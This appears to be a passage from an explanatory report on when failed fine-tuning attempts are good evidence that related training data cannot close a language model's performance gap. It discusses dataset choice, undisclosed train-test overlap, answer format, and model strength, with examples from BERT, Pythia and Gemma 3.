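If five models fail after fine-tuning on five independently chosen datasets, the chance that fine-tuning on a related dataset can close the gap falls to 3%. If all five use the same dataset, the chance stays at 33%, its value after the first failure, because the other four were then certain to fail too. Real attempts fall somewhere in between, since a run can also fail because of the seed or the training settings.

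The effect of fine-tuning can depend heavily on the dataset. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small mathematical model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. Narrow data is an especially poor test of whether fine-tuning can work. Extra training on HANS-like examples fixed BERT's errors on garden-path sentences only when the examples included sentences of that type. Someone who saw only the narrower training would have been right about that dataset but too pessimistic about fine-tuning.

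Often nobody outside the company that built a model knows what it was trained on. *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that most developers publish no figures on how much their training data overlaps with the tests. Without this information, readers often can't tell whether a model that failed had really trained on related data, or whether one that passed had trained on the test itself.

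The evidence is also weak if the gap comes from an unfamiliar format. Anyone who did not try multiple-choice practice would have taken the Pythia models' shared failure on MMLU for a lack of ability. If earlier models trained on related questions in a different format, their failures are little evidence of what training in the right format could do. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt is an easy way to check whether format is the problem before fine-tuning.

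A stronger pretrained model can also succeed where weaker ones failed. On the same logic examples, BERT improved far more than two older networks. The equal-training experiments, in which pretraining had a lasting effect, also support this. The failures of small models on garden-path sentences are therefore poor evidence that a much larger model would fail, especially if it can reason before answering.

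Related data is much less likely to help when a model already handles the format and the general task. The largest Gemma 3, for example, usually misread sentences like the chef one but nearly always answered the same questions correctly when the wording was unambiguous, so an unfamiliar format can't explain its errors. More ordinary reading questions would mostly give Gemma practice at something it already does well. The equal-training results support this, since newer models had probably had more practice already and gained comparatively little from additional task data. To help with a gap like Gemma's, related data probably has to include sentences that mislead the model in the same way.
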